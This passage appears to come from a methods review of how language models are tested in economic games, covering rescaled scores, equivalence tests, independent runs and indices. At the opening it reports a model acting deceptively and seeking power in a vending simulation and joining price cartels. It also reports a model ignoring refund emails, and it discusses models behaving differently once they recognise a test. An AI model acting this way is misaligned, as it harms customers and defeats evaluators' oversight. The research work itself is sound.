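Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest cooperation rate of Affonso's 25 models in the prisoner's dilemma, but Andon Labs found it deceptive and power-seeking in its effort to win Vending-Bench. This could mean that the games fail to predict conduct. However, Opus 4.6 also took part in price cartels, which are a form of cooperation between competing shops. The prisoner's dilemma may therefore have measured its willingness to cooperate with a partner quite well, without measuring how it treats people outside the partnership. One model is far too little evidence to decide between these explanations, especially since the two tests gave it different goals.

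A proper test of whether game scores track conduct at work needs many models and the same measures for each. With ten models, the rank correlation between the two has to exceed about 0.65 to be significant at the usual 5% level. It also helps to combine several games, as Haesevoets and colleagues did with people.

If the scores don't carry over, changing the setting in steps could help researchers find out why. The first step would present the vending machine's pricing decision as a bare game with two prices and their profits. Later steps would add the story, free emails between the sellers, customers who can lose money, and finally the full simulated year. The profits from keeping or breaking an agreement would stay the same throughout. If a model starts breaking agreements when the emails are added, negotiation affects its behavior. If it starts only in the full-year version, it may have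 lost track of its promises among thousands of messages.

#### Knowing that it is a test

Games and work also differ in whether the model believes that its actions affect anyone. A model's conduct alone does not reveal what it believes. Opus 5 gave the lack of a clear penalty as its reason for ignoring refund emails. That reason could apply just as well to a real shop, so it does not show that the model thought its customers were unreal.

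Recognising a test could make a model behave better, because it thinks somebody is evaluating it, or worse, because it thinks nobody gets hurt. SILICA's recognition probe does not measure whether a model thinks it is in a test. A model can name the prisoner's dilemma and still believe that another person will receive the points, and a model that fails to name a game may still find the situation artificial.

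A researcher could measure the effect by keeping the task and payoffs fixed and varying only the signs that the setting is real. The researcher could tell the model that the customers are simulated in one version, give them ordinary names and order histories in another, and say nothing in a third. After the task, the researcher could ask the model to estimate how likely it is that real people were involved. Asking beforehand would suggest a test and could change the model's behavior, much as the emotion ratings changed how often Liu and colleagues' models punished.

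## From game scores to a comparison of models

Scores from different games are on different scales. In the four games that Tewolde and colleagues used, moving from universal defection to full cooperation raises each player's payoff by 0.5 points in the public goods game, 1 in the prisoner's dilemma, 3 in the traveler's dilemma and 6 in the trust game. A plain average of points would give the trust game twelve times the weight of the public goods game, only because its payoffs are larger.

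### A common scale for earnings

The usual solution is to measure earnings against two fixed points of each game:

score = (earnings − equilibrium earnings) / (optimum − equilibrium earnings).

As in CoopEval, 0 stands for universal defection and 1 for full cooperation. Heavy punishment can push a group's score below 0.

In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, the two points are 40 and 52 tokens a round. Without punishment, players who contribute *c* tokens on average earn 40 + 0.6*c*, because rewards cancel out within the group. Any shortfall from this amount is therefore the cost of punishment, counting both what punishers spend and what their targets lose, and

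score = *c*/20 − cost of punishment/12.

This calculation assumes that all players receive the second endowment of 20 tokens. The endowment is mentioned in the methods section only for members of the sanctioning group, but in an example in the appendix, a player outside that group has 20 tokens from the second stage. The results for o1-mini confirm that players outside the group received it too. Average earnings were 39.83 tokens, but they could not have exceeded 20 + 0.6 × 5.39 + 0.28 × 20 = 28.8 tokens if only the 28% of o1-mini players who chose sanctions had received the second endowment.

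| Model | Contribution | Expected earnings without punishment | Actual earnings | Cost of punishment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 48.23 | 48.07 | 0.16 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.71 | 51.23 | 46.83 | 4.40 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.34 | 48.60 | 45.71 | 2.89 | 0.48 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.28 | 45.57 | 43.71 | 1.86 | 0.31 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.24 | 45.54 | 43.49 | 2.05 | 0.29 |
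| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.07 | 46.64 | 41.47 | 5.17 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.88 | 48.93 | 41.40 | 7.53 | 0.12 |
| o1-mini | 5.39 | 43.23 | 39.83 | 3.40 | −0.01 |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.57 | 47.54 | 36.95 | 10.59 | −0.25 |

Llama contributed more than GPT-4o but scored lower because of punishment. GPT-4o mini contributed the second most but scored close to zero for the same reason. According to Lo Iacono and colleagues' figures, the people in the original experiment scored about 0.89 in their final round. That score isn't directly comparable with the models' scores, which are averages over all rounds.

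The cost of punishment also shows which model's players punished hardest. At the stated total loss of 4 tokens per punishment token, o1-mini's players assigned an average of 0.85 punishment tokens a round. Only the 28% of them in the sanctioning group could punish, so each member of that group assigned about 3, compared with 1.1 for Llama. These counts are less certain than the costs because the appendix's example doesn't match the stated loss. In the example, a player who assigns 4 punishment tokens and receives 6 has 10 of 20 tokens left, which fits a loss of 1 token per punishment token received instead of 3. If the program calculated punishment that way, the players assigned twice as many punishment tokens, but the costs in the table stay the same.

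The paper also reports cumulative earnings. Dividing these by 15 rounds gives averages slightly different from the reported ones for five of the nine models, and the paper does not explain why. The largest difference is for o3-mini at medium effort, whose score would be 0.24 instead of 0.12. The order of the models does not change.

Even on a common scale, the same behaviour can score differently in different games. Suppose two players each cooperate at random half the time. With the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0), they each earn 2.25 on average and score 0.63. With the payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues used (3, 2, 1 and 0), they each earn 1.5 and score 0.50.

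The score also means something different for one player than for a group. When all players are copies of one model, the average score measures how well the group did. In cross-play, a model's own score measures what its user would earn, and exploiting others raises it. In the second of these games, for example, a player who defects against a cooperator scores 2 and the cooperator scores −1.

### Testing whether a model matches people

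Comparing models with people requires a rule for what counts as a match. An ordinary significance test is unsuitable, because a small study can miss a large difference. Suppose a model contributes 65% of its endowment on average in three runs, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and people contribute 50%. The difference is not significant at the usual 5% level, but that does not show that the model plays like people.

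Unlike an ordinary significance test, an equivalence test starts from the assumption that the model differs from the human benchmark. The researcher sets a margin, the largest difference that still counts as a match. The model passes only if the 90% confidence interval for its difference from the benchmark lies entirely inside the margin. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each end of the margin. Bin Tareaf set the margins before the first run, at 0.05 of the sum for ultimatum offers and dictator giving, 0.07 for the trust game and 0.10 for public goods contributions.

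Over 30 runs, Llama 3.1 8B contributed an average of 0.55 of its endowment in the first round, with a standard deviation of 0.10 between runs. The human benchmark is 0.50.

1. The standard error is 0.10/√30 = 0.018.
2. For 30 runs, the 90% interval extends 1.70 standard errors to each side, or 0.031.
3. The difference from people is 0.05, so the interval runs from 0.019 to 0.081.
4. Both ends lie between −0.10 and 0.10, so the model passes.

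The interval excludes zero, so Llama also differs significantly from people. Both results are correct because Llama contributes a little more than people do, but the difference is smaller than the margin.

The table gives SILICA's results. For the prisoner's dilemma, Bin Tareaf checked only whether a model's average fell within a range of human averages.

| Measure | Human benchmark | Margin | Models that match |
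|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods, round 1 | 0.50 | ±0.10 | 8 of 11 |
| Public goods, round 10 | 0.15 | ±0.10 | 0 of 11 |
| Ultimatum offer | 0.40 | ±0.05 | 1 of 12 |
| Dictator giving | 0.28 | ±0.05 | 0 of 12 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, cooperation | 0.20 to 0.50 | – | 0 of 12 |

The models thus resemble people mainly at the start of the public goods game. In the last round, Qwen3-32B contributed nothing and the other ten contributed at least 0.48. In the prisoner's dilemma, two models cooperated at most 7% of the time, and the other ten at least 73%.

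One of the eight matches in round one is borderline. Qwen2.5-7B contributed 0.40 with no reported variation, exactly 0.10 below the human benchmark. It counts as a match because the rule includes the edge of the margin. If it had given 7 points instead of 8, it would not have matched.

#### What a matching average leaves out

Several models may have matched people in round one simply by choosing the midpoint. Every run of Qwen3-14B and Qwen1.5-7B started with a contribution of exactly half. People's contributions vary much more, but the equivalence test cannot detect this difference because it compares only means.

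A measure of distance between distributions can detect differences that a comparison of means misses. If every copy of a model gives 10 of 20 points, while half of a human group gives 0 and the other half gives 20, the means are identical, but matching the two distributions would require shifting choices by 10 points on average, or half the range. Bin Tareaf used such a measure, the Wasserstein distance, only for the 11–20 game, where he had the full human distribution. Most of his other benchmarks are averages from meta-analyses.

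The test also treats the human benchmark as exact, though it is an estimate. If the benchmark of 0.50 had a standard error of 0.03, the interval for Llama would run from about −0.01 to 0.11 and the model would fail the test. Three of the seven human benchmarks rest on a single experiment.

People in different places can also differ by more than the margin. In Herrmann and colleagues' experiments without punishment, Melbourne and St. Gallen differed by 0.26 of the endowment, so with a margin of 0.10 one human group would fail to match the other. Bin Tareaf acknowledges that his benchmarks come mostly from students in Europe, North America and Israel, and that a model that misses them may still resemble people in general.

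#### Whether human play is the right target

A model that stands in for human participants is meant to behave like them, so it should be compared with the population the researcher wants to study. For an agent that acts on somebody's behalf, behaving like people can be a poor result. In the prisoner's dilemma of Tewolde and colleagues, a group's score equals its cooperation rate, so a group that cooperated 37% of the time, as people do in one-shot games, would score only 0.37.

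The earnings scale has the opposite weakness, because it gives a higher score to any behaviour that increases the players' earnings, including a price agreement at customers' expense. It also leaves open whether to judge a model by its own user's earnings or by the whole group's. A study should state which of these counts as success before it ranks the models.

### How many independent results a study has

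In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' study, a typical model's 525 contribution decisions come from only five independent runs of 105 decisions each.

How much this matters depends on how similar the decisions within a run are. If *r* is the correlation between two decisions from the same run, 525 decisions in groups of 105 carry roughly as much information about the average as

525 / (1 + 104*r*)

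independent decisions. That is 525 if *r* is 0, about 46 if it is 0.1, and about 10 if it is 0.5. If all decisions in a run are identical, it is 5. A confidence interval based on 525 decisions would then be about ten times too narrow.

The safe method is to calculate one average per run and compare those. For earnings per round, the paper reports standard deviations of 5.39 tokens for Llama and 1.20 for GPT-4o. These appear to describe variation between runs, because the two models that played only once have no standard deviation. If so, GPT-4o's lead of 1.24 tokens has a 95% interval from about −5.4 to 7.9. On the common scale, the lead is 0.10, with an interval from −0.45 to 0.66. The rescored table therefore shows that GPT-4o's groups did better than Llama's in these runs, but doesn't establish that they generally do.

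Affonso's table of cooperation rates treats each game as one observation. For Claude Opus 4.6's 72 games, the 95% interval runs from 63.8% to 79.3%. Treating its roughly 720 decisions as independent would have given an interval less than half as wide. Affonso calls these Wilson intervals, which are meant for yes-or-no outcomes, but the printed values match the ordinary confidence interval for an average over games.

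When the claim is about a class of models, the unit changes again, to the individual model. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' study includes three reasoning models, all from OpenAI (o1-mini, o1-preview, and o3-mini at three levels of effort). More runs would show more precisely how these three play, but not whether reasoning models from other companies play the same way.

#### Many comparisons

With 25 models, there are 300 pairs to compare. Even if all the models played alike, testing every pair at the 5% level would produce about 15 significant differences on average. Affonso instead concentrates on a few contrasts, such as trends within a company.

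Bin Tareaf uses the Holm procedure, which sets a stricter threshold when there are more tests. It ranks the *k* p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest must be below 0.05/*k*, the next below 0.05/(*k* − 1), and so on until one fails. With 182 comparisons, for example, the smallest p-value must be below 0.00027.

Small studies may have too few runs to meet such thresholds. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' study, seven of the nine model settings have five runs each. These seven form 21 pairs, so the smallest p-value would have to be below 0.0024. An exact rank test, which uses only the order of the results, gives a p-value of 0.0079 even if all five runs of one model beat all five of another, so no pair could pass. With six runs each, the smallest possible p-value falls to 0.0022, just low enough for a first significant result.

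#### Models that always do the same thing

More runs add little when a model's results hardly vary. Six of the twelve models Bin Tareaf tested each had the same cooperation rate in all 30 baseline runs of the prisoner's dilemma, so the usual confidence interval has zero width. The chance of a different result in another run could still be as high as 9.5%, at the 95% confidence level.

The choice of prompt is a larger source of uncertainty than variation between runs, since two models that always cooperated under the baseline prompt stopped cooperating entirely when given a selfish persona. For such models, ten prompts with three runs each are more informative than one prompt with 30 runs. The study should report how much results vary between prompts as well as between runs.

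Near-constant behaviour also distorts *I*², a common measure of how much models differ. *I*² is the share of the variation between results that is not due to random error within each model. When that error is almost zero, even a tiny difference between models pushes *I*² towards 100%. *I*² reached 100% for four of SILICA's five main outcomes. The standard deviation of the models' averages, which was 0.36 for cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, is easier to interpret.

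### Results across 38 games

The table shows the results behind Affonso's claim that models coordinate similarly but differ in how much they cooperate. The coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by the mean) for cooperation comes from his table of 25 rates.

| Measure | Lowest model | Highest model | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination rate | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
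| Strategic depth | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Competitiveness | 0.28 | 0.38 | – |
| Trust | 0.03 | 0.66 | – |
| Cooperation rate | 0.015 | 0.715 | 0.52 |

Measured by the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), models vary almost nine times as much in cooperation as in coordination. But the coefficient depends on whether the researcher counts cooperative moves or defections. Counting defections leaves the standard deviation at 20 percentage points but raises the mean from 39% to 61%, so the coefficient falls from 0.52 to 0.34. A high mean also keeps the coefficient for coordination low.

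Standard deviations don't have this problem when both measures are rates. For coordination, the coefficient of variation is 0.06 and the mean lies between 0.62 and 0.85, so the standard deviation must be between about 4 and 5 percentage points. Cooperation thus varies four to five and a half times as much as coordination, which is a smaller difference than the one between their coefficients of variation.

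The choice of games may also partly explain why the models' averages are close. One of the six coordination games is matching pennies, in which one player wants the choices to match and the other wants them to differ. Good players match half the time, so including this game brings the models' averages closer together.

Similar scores do not show that models play rationally either, since they could all make the same mistake. Affonso's measures of strategic depth include distance from the equilibrium, but the equilibrium he states for one game seems to be wrong. In his version of the 11–20 game, both players receive what they ask for if their requests add up to 20 or less. Otherwise the lower request wins, and ties are split. The first rule never applies, because the smallest possible total is 22. He gives 15 each as the equilibrium, but a player who asks for 14 against 15 would win the whole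 14 instead of sharing. Under the rules as described, players would keep undercutting each other until both asked for 11.

#### Cooperation, bargaining and trust

Affonso's finding that cooperative models do not bargain more softly is based on cross-play. In one of his bargaining games, the Nash demand game, two players each claim a share of 100 tokens, and both get nothing if their claims total more than 100.

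This evidence doesn't cover the most cooperative models, the four Claude models that cooperated about 70% of the time. They never took part in cross-play, where the highest cooperation rate was Gemini 3 Flash's 56.8%. Affonso writes that Anthropic's models claimed 32% to 41%, while OpenAI's newest models claimed more. If so, the company with the most cooperative models also had models that made some of the lowest demands. The article doesn't report a correlation between the two measures, so it's still unclear whether cooperation predicts bargaining.

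Low demands are also hard to interpret. If two players each claim 41 of the 100 tokens, 18 go to nobody. A player who claims less than half may be generous, or may only be cautious about the combined claims exceeding 100.

Trust and cooperation seem to be related, except in Llama 3.3 70B, which cooperated only 19.9% of the time but had a trust index of 0.59, slightly above Anthropic's average of 0.57. The rank correlation between cooperation and trust across the seven companies' averages is 0.18, but it rises to 0.89 without Meta, whose only model in this comparison is Llama. Seven companies are too few for a firm conclusion, but Llama's scores show that a general index could describe a single model badly.

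### One index or a profile

A single index makes the choice of a model for a task explicit. It also makes it harder for researchers to highlight whichever of 38 games supports their argument. Averaging reduces noise as well. If four measures have independent errors of the same size, the error of their average is half as large.

Summarizing a model in a single number works best when the measures describe the same thing. Affonso looked for common dimensions in measures such as how consistently a model plays and how it acts in the first round. The strongest dimension explained 24.8% of the variation and the second 10.1%. With 25 models, unrelated measures would spread the variation over up to 24 dimensions, about 4% each, so the measures are partly related. But a score based on the strongest dimension would still leave out about three quarters of the variation between models.

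The choice of weights can also change which model ranks first. Suppose an index combines the share of the endowment contributed with the earnings score in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game. Llama scores 0.94 on contributions and 0.57 on earnings, while GPT-4o scores 0.69 and 0.67. With equal weights, Llama leads by 0.75 to 0.68, but GPT-4o leads if contributions count for less than about 29% of the index. The data can't determine the right weights, which depend on whether one cares more about willingness to contribute or about what the group ends up with.

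Tewolde and colleagues average four games that share a scale and a stated goal, so their index is easy to justify, but it can still hide a failure. Under contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averages 0.56 but scores −0.31 in the public goods game, which would matter to a user who needs an agent for group projects. The −0.31 is also very uncertain, because dividing by a payoff gap of only 0.5 points turns an uncertainty of 0.62 points into one of 1.25 on the common scale.

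A profile is therefore the better main result. For a study of norm enforcement, it should report cooperation against each type of opponent, the targets and cost of punishment, and the group's earnings after that cost. Each number should have an interval based on independent runs. Researchers can add an index for a specific use, with weights chosen before they see the results.

### Grades of claim

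SILICA also grades how far a finding can support a general claim.

| Grade | What a finding must do | Findings that reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Hold under the baseline prompt in at least one model | All others |
| Robust | Also keep its direction in at least 80% of the prompt variations in three model families, and survive the altered payoffs | Groups settle on a common name |
| Transferable | Also pass the equivalence test against people, with transcripts that fit the mechanism found in human experiments | None |

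The grades are useful because they apply to each finding separately, so a study can have a robust result about one game and an exploratory result about another. The free riding that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found in o1-mini would be exploratory. They repeated the game with other payoffs and another prompt for o1-mini and Llama, but the robust grade requires three model families.

The analysis plan Bin Tareaf deposited before the first run fixed the equivalence margins and main outcomes but did not include the grades. The grades' cut-offs of 80% and three families are therefore less protected against choices made after seeing the data.

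The lowest grade is also very broad, covering both an effect seen in one model under one prompt and an effect seen in eleven models that changes with the prompt's wording. Reporting the number of models and prompts alongside the grade would distinguish these cases.

The highest grade suits research that uses models in place of people, but not comparisons of agents. A model that reliably defects under every prompt could never reach it, even though that finding would be useful to somebody about to deploy the model. For such comparisons, a better requirement for the top grade would be that the game result predicts what the agent does in a task the researchers had not used before.
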